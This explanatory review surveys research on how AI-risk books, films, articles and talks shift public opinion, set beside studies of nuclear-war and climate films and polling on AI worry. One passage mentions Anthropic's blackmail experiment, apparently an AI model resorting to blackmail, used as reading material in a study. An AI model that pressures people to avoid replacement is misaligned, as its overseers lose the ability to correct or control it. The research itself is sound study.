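The students gave their opinions on four health policies two weeks before the film, straight after it and two weeks later. *The Rainmaker* had its largest effect on support for a new agency to oversee insurers. Compared with students who saw the film about the band, its viewers' support rose by 0.43 points on a five-point scale, and 0.34 points of that change remained two weeks later. The film had no effect on support for "government-run healthcare", which Democrats and Republicans had been arguing about since 2009. Its effects on support for the other two proposals, to expand Medicare and to offer an optional public insurance plan, were between 0.16 and 0.30 points. *As Good as It Gets* clearly moved opinion only on the optional plan.

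Adkins and Castle think that viewers who expect entertainment aren't on guard, and that opinions move more easily on questions that parties and journalists haven't already argued over. The insurance agency was the least debated of the four proposals, but it was also the closest to the plot of *The Rainmaker*, so the experiment can't show whether the lack of debate or the link to the plot mattered. With two films, four policies and two later surveys, there were also 16 comparisons, so some of the weaker results could be luck, though the result for the agency is too strong to explain that way.

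Adkins and Castle also report that viewers' politics made no difference to how they responded. This is less certain, because dividing 268 students by film and party leaves groups so small that only a very large difference would show up. If their main result carries over to AI, which nobody has tested, a film about a careless AI company might make viewers keener on inspecting such companies without changing what they think of AI.

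### The phrase "killer robots"

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots" to attract attention, and defenders of the weapons accuse the campaigners of scaring people with images from films. Both sides assume that the phrase influences people. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this assumption in a 2018 study, which they summarise in Good Authority.

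Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which hit films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked half the sample about the films before asking for their opinion of the weapons, and the other half afterwards. If films frighten people about such weapons, a reminder of the films just beforehand should make people more hostile to them.

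Neither the phrase nor the order made a detectable difference to the public at large. Most people who explained their opinion in their own words gave moral or military reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike the weapons because of what they would do, not because of a slogan. It's also possible that the slogan could add little, because opposition was already high and the words "autonomous weapons" may bring *The Terminator* to mind on their own.

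Devoted fans were the exception. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and even more so if they had answered the film questions first. Young and Carpenter call the effect among fans strong but give no figure for it.

Self-selection could explain why fans are more opposed in general, but not the effect of the reminder, because the order of the questions was random. That effect is evidence of priming. Fans seem to have picked up something from films that they apply to weapons when reminded of it, although this doesn't prove that films turned them against the weapons. An effect that appears in only one part of a sample is also more likely to be a fluke. Fans' opposition to these weapons is compatible with the surveys in which they liked AI at least as much as other people did.

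### Do extinction stories distract from immediate harms?

Critics of books such as *Superintelligence* often argue that talk of extinction does harm even if it makes nobody panic. They say that people have limited attention, and that stories about the end of the world draw it away from less gripping problems, such as a biased loan program. They also say this benefits companies, because politicians who worry about hypothetical machines leave existing products alone.

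Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a version of this argument in Scientific American in 2023. They wanted people to focus on the harm AI already causes and accused corporate laboratories of feeding the hype, for example with a 155-page Microsoft paper that claimed to find "intelligence" in GPT-4. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors of Nature wrote in the same year that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* blamed popular books in particular, saying that Tegmark and Bostrom tell wonderful stories that make their subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

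*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether reading about AI's existential risks makes individual people less concerned about its immediate harms. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each participant saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

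People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also rated it as more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could be chance. If the distraction argument is right, they should have become less concerned about immediate harms.

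The second experiment came closest to finding a distraction effect. In it, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just misses the usual standard of statistical significance after correcting for the number of comparisons. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. The larger third experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could also be chance. Half of the people in the second experiment were British and nobody in the third was, so there could still be a small effect in Britain.

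People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is a more careful claim than the paper's title. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, goes further than either and says it is simply untrue that such discussion distracts from present problems.

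The evidence counts heavily against the claim when it comes to readers' own worries. But the critics are also concerned about institutions, which Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't measure. Institutions can have too little time or space for both subjects, even if a person can worry about both. A newspaper has one front page, and a committee that spends its hearings on superintelligence can't spend them on facial recognition. President Biden's 2023 executive order covered both dangerous models and discrimination, which shows that one policy can address both subjects, though one example can't show how often they compete.

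### Longer articles

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* reports an experiment that Betty Hou and colleagues ran between January and May 2026. They paid Americans without a background in computer science to answer questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. They excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong, which left 815 people.

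Most of these people read a neutral explanation of either chatbots or recommendation systems, written in humanlike or plainer language. The humanlike version of one article said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plainer version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". When Hou and colleagues pooled the results for the two topics, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Critics who want journalists to stop writing that AI "thinks" may still be right that the word is inaccurate, but reading one such article doesn't seem to change people's opinions.

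Another 97 people read a packet about catastrophe, which contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety report on catastrophic risks, a New York Times article about Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of the blackmail experiment that also features in *The AI Doc*. These readers became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and their average rating fell from 2.25 to 1.85 on a five-point scale. Their faith in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. Other opinions changed less.

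| What readers were asked about | Change after reading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on society (five-point scale) | −0.40 | Very strong |
| Faith in safety testing (five-point scale) | −0.32 | Strong |
| Fear of losing control of AI (five-point scale) | −0.14 | Inconclusive |
| AI will replace human experts | +9 percentage points | Inconclusive |
| AI will be as good as doctors | −4 points | Inconclusive |
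| AI will be as good as teachers | +4 points | Inconclusive |
| Would prefer an AI doctor | −6 points | Inconclusive |
| Would prefer AI teachers for children | −4 points | Inconclusive |
| AI can replace human company | −3 points | Inconclusive |
| The six questions on replacing people, combined | 0 points | Moderate, for no change |
| Users' responsibility for harm (average rank, 1 to 3) | +0.02 | Moderate, for no change |
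| Developers' responsibility for harm (average rank, 1 to 3) | +0.05 | Moderate, for no change |
| The AI's own responsibility for harm (average rank, 1 to 3) | −0.07 | Inconclusive |

Measured concern about loss of control fell even among people who had just read that AI might escape human control, probably because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after. The first set included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, while the second included the much stronger claim that people may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, but least among people who had read about catastrophe. All the groups started at about 3.2. The catastrophe readers ended at 3.07 and the other four groups at between 2.44 and 2.88. Hou and colleagues don't test this difference, but it suggests that the packet did make people more worried about losing control.

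The two clear effects look larger in the same comparison, because readers of the neutral packets became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society and about safety testing. Compared with them, readers of the catastrophe material ended up about half a point more negative on both.

Hou and colleagues also had people describe a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading. They report strong evidence that the catastrophe packet led people to describe AI in more humanlike terms, but the figure they give is in the range they treat as inconclusive elsewhere.

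In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle, 2026), 1,150 people in Germany read a short invented news article about robots that work beside people in factories. The article was favourable or unfavourable and dealt with jobs, safety or workers' autonomy. Its tone affected how risky, useful and valuable people thought such robots were. People who read a favourable article seemed to add up the benefits and subtract the risks, but among those who read an unfavourable one, the benefits counted for less with people who saw more risk. As in most framing research, the articles differed in their facts as well as their tone.

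Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on AI or had studied it at graduate level. Each read one of four texts: an extract by Stuart Russell on the problem of giving machines the right goals, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on rapid progress towards superintelligence, or an ordinary Wired article as a control. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's extract the most convincing of the four.

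Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Only 21% knew Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and people who knew it were less likely to think that the risks were overstated. Field infers that some experts aren't worried because they haven't come across the arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, which would produce the same pattern. The small experiment also fits poorly with Field's explanation, because giving sceptics an argument to read did not change many minds.

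### Which warnings make people want to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings would make Americans most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each. For each question, they picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

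Among the message themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The order of the lower themes depends partly on individual messages. One about a chatbot acting as a therapist did so badly that it pulled down the whole mental health theme, and better messages about extinction might have raised the existential risk theme.

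This method forces people to choose, so it ranks the messages but doesn't show how persuasive each one is. Someone who found all 18 persuasive would still have to call some of them the least compelling. The method also relies on people to predict what would make them act, and nobody in the test signed anything. Another weakness of the winning theme is that people in the researchers' focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the subject with politics, and thought retraining was their own responsibility.

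Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons for the failure of extinction messages, and cite low search interest in AI extinction as further support.

1. People who are reminded of death defend themselves by rejecting the message and holding on to what they already believe. Psychologists call this terror management theory. Trippenbach and colleagues think it explains why a line like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets attention but not support.
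2. People underestimate exponential growth, so they don't find it plausible that AI could improve very fast.
3. People engage more with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI, and other results only partly fit their theory. If reminders of death make people reject a message, messages about weapons of mass destruction should also have failed. They also recommend talking about teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, although this also reminds people of death. And in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues, warnings of catastrophe moved people's opinions in the direction of the warning.

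The second reason applies to a long scenario about self-improving machines, but a reader can understand a one-sentence warning without thinking about growth rates. The third fits best, since jobs and children are part of everyday life. However, people without children ranked the children theme second, and mental health did poorly although it is also very personal. A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated it less likely than immediate harms whatever they had read, and people have little reason to sign a petition against something they don't expect to happen.

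Trippenbach and Scala, who ran the test, are also campaigners. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand rules for AI. They wrote the messages themselves, after a five-country survey in June had already led the foundation to favour jobs and relationships, so there is reason to want another team to repeat the test. But they take existential risk seriously, so they weren't trying to discredit it. They hope that public anger about chatbots and children will lead to safety testing, audits and legal liability, which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe, though they concede that it might lead only to age limits.

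### Belief, concern, priority and action

Extinction warnings changed opinions in two experiments and ranked last among the warnings compared in a third. The results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi mainly measured beliefs about what AI could do. Hou and colleagues also asked whether AI was good or bad for society, which is closer to measuring concern. Trippenbach and colleagues measured how willing people said they were to act on one warning compared with another.

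A person can change on one of these without changing on the others. Someone who reads the catastrophe packet may decide that AI is more dangerous than they thought, but still prefer to sign a petition about chatbots for children because they can picture what it would achieve. Someone might also make jobs their top concern without believing anything new about them. Similarly, *The Rainmaker* made viewers more supportive of a new agency to oversee insurers, but not of government-run healthcare.

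Priority is the least studied of the four. A campaign trying to change an election needs voters to care more about AI than about prices or crime, and none of these experiments shows that a warning can do that. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other issues and whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports results only for AI's capability, likelihood and impact.

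### Why a book or film might work differently

The texts in these experiments are very short compared with the works they stand in for. One experiment used five headlines, while *Superintelligence* gives its readers hours of argument and answers many of their objections. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to read that book or to watch *The AI Doc*. Of the two experiments with whole films, one used a film about a friendly robot and the other a film about a crooked insurer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a book talk at Harvard, which is something closer to a full argument, but its participants had chosen to attend.

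Most of the researchers also asked their questions within minutes of the reading. Only the two film experiments followed people for longer, and both stopped after two weeks. An effect can fade after that, or grow if people start noticing news about AI. People who answer the same question twice in an hour may also guess what the researcher is looking for. Adkins and Castle avoided this by pretending to study film ratings, whereas Hou and colleagues called their study "Views of AI".

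Hoes and Gilardi, as well as Hou and colleagues, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Over 60% of Hou's readers were under 40, and nearly 90% had used a chatbot. They had to pay attention for their answers to count, while someone at home can put a book down after ten pages or look at their phone during a film. The experiments therefore probably exaggerate the effect of a text on someone who comes across it by chance, though they may understate its effect on someone who sought it out.

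Researchers could avoid several of these problems by giving free copies of a book to a random half of the people who ask for one, then surveying everyone who asked six months later. This would test the book on people who wanted it while keeping the assignment random.

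## Studies that question audiences before and after

In March 2026 about 180 people attended a lecture at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Many of them answered the same questions before and after the lecture. They had chosen to attend and heard about an hour of argument, far more than most experiments offer. But nobody surveyed an audience at a different lecture for comparison, so it is harder to tell why the Harvard audience's answers changed.

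### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, one of the book's two authors, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. Audience questions took another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

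Kestin and Soares asked audience members before and after a talk how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that the companies developing it carried on largely unimpeded. Before the talk, 129 people answered, and 113 did afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match both answers for 89 people, whose average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 gave the same answer twice.

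Instead of giving an exact number, people chose one of seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Kestin and Soares calculated averages using the midpoint of each range. Somebody who went from 39% to 41% would count as rising 20 points, from 30% to 50%, while somebody who went from 41% to 59% would count as not moving. The median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order, moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Kestin and Soares describe this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which is three times the rise in the average. But a few people crossing a boundary can shift the median by a whole range even if most of the audience chooses the same range as before.

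The people who had known least about the subject changed their minds most.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
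| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The result for the ten experts depends on two of them. If each of those two moved down one range in the middle of the scale, the average would fall by 4 points. Kestin and Soares accept that the result is weak evidence of a trend.

The contrast between newcomers and well-informed people is firmer. All the groups began with similar estimates, so the well-informed had just as much room to raise theirs, and they had probably heard most of the arguments before. However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk. People who had just heard several new arguments might have decided that they had known less than they thought, which would put those who changed their minds in the less familiar groups.

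The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. AI researchers who answered a similar question about the risk in 2023 gave a median of 5%, though they weren't told to assume that companies would go unimpeded. Self-selection alone can't explain why the same people gave different answers an hour later, but it limits the result to people willing to give up an evening to hear this argument, who may be readier than others to accept it.

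Politeness is a more direct problem, because everyone in the room had just listened to Soares for an hour and knew which answer he would like. An anonymous form only partly removes that pressure. Forty people filled in only the first survey, and if people who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the averages exaggerate the rise. A comparison group at a lecture on an unrelated subject would have shown how much estimates rise when people answer the question twice. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had a personal interest in the result.

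People's confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But newcomers gained the most confidence, 0.8 points, after listening to one speaker for an hour, and that could equally be because they hadn't yet heard anyone argue the other side well.

### Single articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival, had run simpler tests three years earlier. In the first round, in December 2022, 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video about AI and extinction, with 50 people assigned to each item. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.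 They also listed the three events they thought most likely to cause extinction. Depending on the item, 26% to 64% of people added AI to their list or moved it higher, and videos had a somewhat larger effect than articles.

The Existential Risk Observatory recruited 350 Americans for a second round in April 2023, which tested seven news items and added a question about how concerned people were.

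| Item | Added AI to the list or ranked it higher | Change in estimated chance of extinction | Change in concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about +8 points | +1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | +9 points | +1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | +9 points | +1.3 |
| Time, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | +11 points | +1.3 |
| Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about +4 points | +1.3 |
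| Fox News article | about 30% | about +4 points | +0.9 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about +8 points | +0.7 |

Yudkowsky's article raised the estimated chance of extinction most, though an article of his in Time may also have put off MacAskill's rich donor.

The Observatory attributes the differences to trust. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time, compared with 55% and 62% for the two Fox News items. This explanation is plausible, but the items also differed in length, speaker and content. With 50 people per item, the gap between The Economist and CNN in the first column is only two people. The Fox News video did about as well as The Economist on one measure and worst of all on another. To its credit, the Observatory published a poor result for an article by its own director, Barten.

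Asking people to list causes of extinction just after they read about AI causing it is close to a memory test. Even so, about half the people who saw the most effective items didn't move AI up their list. The Observatory also counted anyone who moved AI down as showing no effect, so this measure could not show a negative effect.

Nobody knows whether the changes lasted, because the Observatory didn't question these people again. Its first report cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, and its second called for longer studies. These were quick, cheap tests by a campaigning group, and Hoes and Gilardi's randomised experiments have since provided better evidence that short texts can make people think AI is more dangerous. The best evidence with longer follow-ups and larger audiences comes from studies of films about other disasters.

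### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which Soviet missiles destroy Kansas City and people in the surrounding towns and farms slowly die of radiation sickness. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) describes the effects people expected it to have. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, and one boasted that the network, ABC, was doing "a $7 million advertising job for our issue". Conservatives predicted public hysteria. Doctors in one antinuclear group kept the next day free for distraught viewers.

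Helplines received few calls after the film aired. For *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), researchers telephoned parents the night after the broadcast and found that older children had been more upset than younger ones, but that children overall had not been very upset. Six months later, one high school student told the New York Times that the film had something to do with how they would vote, while another said he and his friends thought it was a flop.

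Social scientists studied the film dozens of times. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviews their results, which differ sharply depending on what each study measured.

- Salience rose. People thought about nuclear war more often, but this faded after several weeks.
- Their picture of a nuclear war became bleaker. They expected fewer shelters, less food and medical care, and a smaller chance of surviving.
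- Some people were more worried, and the worry lasted at least a couple of weeks.
- Opinions on arms control and defence spending stayed the same in study after study, whether researchers asked minutes or months later.

A 1970 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had similar results. The film made viewers more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, but did not change the policies they wanted.

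One of the most useful studies of *The Day After* also followed people who hadn't watched it. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found many of the changes across the whole sample. They would have attributed these changes to watching the film if they had questioned only viewers, and might have concluded that the film did very little if they had only compared viewers with non-viewers afterwards. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the newspaper articles and arguments that reached non-viewers were largely about the film. The Harvard study can't separate the effect of a talk from that of the publicity around it either, although an hour leaves little time for publicity to have an effect.

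Schofield and Pavelchak also disagree with part of Fiske's summary. Fiske found no effect on whether people felt able to help prevent a war, but Schofield and Pavelchak found that people felt less able. They describe the overall reaction as depressive, yet people, especially viewers, became more likely to say that they would join in antinuclear activities. The number who did so is uncertain. Fiske reports that people who contacted antinuclear groups mostly wanted information, and that the White House did not receive a large number of calls, whereas Overpeck reports so many calls that the operators needed a day to count them.

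In *Before and after the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans before and after *The Day After* was broadcast, on the same evening. Opinions about weapons had not shifted, but President Reagan had gained support. The researchers call this a "rally-round-the-flag" effect, the kind of boost that leaders often get in a crisis.

### What Reagan wrote

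Reagan had seen the film six weeks early, at Camp David. In his *Diary Entry* (1983) for 10 October, he called it "very effective" and wrote that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". Campaigners for a nuclear freeze wanted people to draw the opposite conclusion about weapons from the same images.

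Two days before the broadcast, in another *Diary Entry* (1983), Reagan called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over". He planned to present it as a reason to continue his policies. George Shultz, the secretary of state, appeared on ABC as soon as it ended and told viewers that preventing nuclear war had been the aim of American policy for decades. *The Day After* shows a terrible problem and offers no remedy, so Shultz could supply one. That may help explain the rise in Reagan's support, though the survey can't separate the effect of Shultz's interview from that of the film.

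Overpeck finds no immediate effect on Reagan's foreign policy. Reagan went ahead with placing new missiles in Europe and sped up research on a defence against Soviet ones. In the November entry he wrote that the Soviet leaders were so afraid of attack that someone should tell them nobody intended to attack. But he didn't link this to the film, and on the same day his generals briefed him on their plans for a nuclear war, which he found "most sobering". Four years later, he and a different Soviet leader signed a treaty to remove the European missiles. His diary is good evidence that the film upset him, but not that it changed what he did.

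### Two films about the climate

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down an ocean current and much of the northern hemisphere freezes within days. In *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed people at a cinema in Norwich, England, who had already bought tickets, and got complete answers from 301 of them before and immediately after the film. Only 5% had come because of an interest in climate or environmental films, and about three-quarters had liked the trailer. Self-selection therefore matters much less here than at Harvard, where people could tell from the event's title what argument they would hear.

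Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, and 61% of viewers didn't change their answer. Viewers also became more concerned about radioactive waste and the loss of species, which have little to do with the plot. But they thought it slightly less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetimes (down from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale). Lowe and colleagues suggest that the disasters were so extreme that people took them for science fiction.

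Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (*Double Impact*, 2004) found the same combination among 1,118 filmgoers in six German cities. After the film, viewers thought climate change less probable but were more willing to act or to demand political action. Many had expected slow warming in distant places, and the film's sudden ice age contradicted that. A work can apparently make people more worried about a danger while making it seem less likely, and a single survey question about "concern" would not show this.

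In Norwich, 44% of viewers said afterwards that they would try to do more about climate change. A month later, eleven of them came to discussion groups and said the urgency had faded as they got on with their lives. One was recycling more. Another had wanted to do something but didn't know what, and a third complained that the film ended without telling viewers what to do. Eleven people are a tiny sample, but those who return to discuss a film are probably among those it affected most.

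For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed representative samples of Americans a week before the film's release and again four weeks later, after three full weekends in cinemas. He compared people who had seen it with people who hadn't. According to The State of SIE, a website about entertainment with social aims, 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, against 72% of non-viewers, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. The comparison group is an advantage over the cinema studies, but viewers could still have differed from non-viewers in ways the adjustments missed, as science fiction fans do.

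The documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), built around a lecture by former vice president Al Gore, made its case with graphs and evidence. Jessica Nolan studied a group of cinema-goers and a group of students, and gave her main results in the title of her paper, *“An Inconvenient Truth” Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010). But a follow-up a month later found little change in what people did, according to The Conversation.

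In *The Al Gore effect*, Jacobsen (2011) used purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, rather than questionnaires, to measure the effect of *An Inconvenient Truth*. Buyers of these offsets pay for emissions cuts elsewhere to make up for their own emissions. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose 50% more in areas within ten miles of a showing than in areas farther away. Purchases in the two groups had followed similar patterns at other times, so the gap doesn't just reflect cinemas choosing greener towns. This is the best evidence from any of these films that viewers acted on what they saw. However, few people bought offsets, and Jacobsen found little sign that the new buyers bought them again a year later. Researchers could use the same method for *The AI Doc* by comparing letters to legislators from towns where cinemas showed it and towns where they didn't.

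### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Viewers of *The Day After* knew that nuclear war was possible because the United States had bombed two cities in 1945, and they had had 38 years to form an opinion. Fiske found that people's picture of nuclear war had changed little since the 1950s, except that about 70% now expected to die in one, up from 40%. Some 77% already supported a nuclear freeze if the Soviet Union joined in, so the film could hardly win over many more people. Even Reagan agreed with the film that a nuclear war would be horrible. Fear was also already subsiding when the film came out, since Americans' expectations of a nuclear war had peaked in 1982, according to Powell.

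Opinions about AI are less settled, so a film or book may have more room to change them. The results for the Harvard newcomers and for the students who watched *The Rainmaker* fit this idea. Those students changed their minds most about a proposal that politicians had hardly discussed. But viewers can't check a story about superintelligence against anything that has happened, so they may dismiss it as fiction, as audiences in Norwich and Germany seem to have dismissed the instant ice age.

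Climate change in 2004 is a closer parallel to AI risk than nuclear war in 1983. Scientists in 2004 were warning about damage that lay mostly in the future, and the public was unsure how seriously to take them. In 1983 almost everyone accepted the danger of nuclear war and argued about the remedy, whereas people still argue about whether AI could cause extinction. If climate change is the better parallel, the failure of *The Day After* to change opinions on policy is weak evidence about whether a popular work can persuade people that the danger from AI is real.

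Fiske also found that hardly any Americans did anything about the threat of nuclear war, such as writing a letter or joining a group, although people in one survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three and most Americans expected to die if it came. She compares the public to a friend of hers with cancer, who has a one in three chance of dying from it but seldom thinks about it and carries on as normal. The few who acted thought about nuclear war often and believed that citizens could prevent it. Someone who left the Harvard lecture believing that AI would more likely than not end in catastrophe could also do nothing. Kestin and Soares asked the audience whether the risk should be a global priority, but not whether they planned to do anything about it or thought it would help.

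## How public concern has moved, and why it is hard to credit any one work

The Harvard lecture changed the answers of a few dozen people. National polls also include people who know a book or film only from a headline or a friend's remark. American polls show a sharp rise in worry about AI in 2023 and a smaller, less consistent rise in 2025 and 2026.

### Worry about AI in general

Since 2021 Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed within two points of that since. The increase came between a survey in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, and the next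 one, around the start of August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

In the months between, millions of people tried ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* also opened a few weeks before the August survey. But the popular books of the 2010s had been on sale for years by then, so they can't explain why concern rose in 2023 and not earlier, though they may have shaped how some people interpreted ChatGPT.

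The trend looks different when Americans are asked whether AI does more harm than good. In 2023, 40% said it did, according to Gallup's survey with Bentley University (Gallup, 2026). That fell to 31% in 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026, with young adults turning against AI most. The latest rise mostly returned opinion to its 2023 level, but someone who saw only the last two figures might mistake it for a new surge of alarm and credit a recent book or film.

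The wording of a question also affects the figures. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five recent surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one, as 37% did in Pew's. In all five, negative views still outnumbered positive ones, by 52% to 9% in Pew's.

By the autumn of 2026, polls often found that most people were worried about AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that eight in ten Americans wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% thought AI was moving too fast, and people had little confidence in either party to manage it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describes similar results from another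 poll in October.

Two of the newest polls found Americans more negative about AI than before. Newpost's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), a Greek report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, says 52% of Americans consider AI bad for humanity, up from 47% in August 2025. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) covers a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October. A larger share than before worried that AI was moving too fast, and a much larger share expected it to harm the environment and schools.

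Neither *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* nor *The AI Doc* focuses on the environment or schooling. Veatch's documentary *Ghost in the Machine* covers environmental damage, but far more people will have heard about a data centre planned for their county, or watched a child do homework with a chatbot, than will have seen the film.

### Fear of extinction

The longest survey series on extinction comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch group that tested articles and videos in 2022 and 2023. The group asks Americans to list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years, and counts how many mention AI, robots or computers without prompting. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* puts the share at 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in the summer of 2026.

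| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| AI among three likeliest causes of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | | 7% | 12% | 15% | 24% | 34% |

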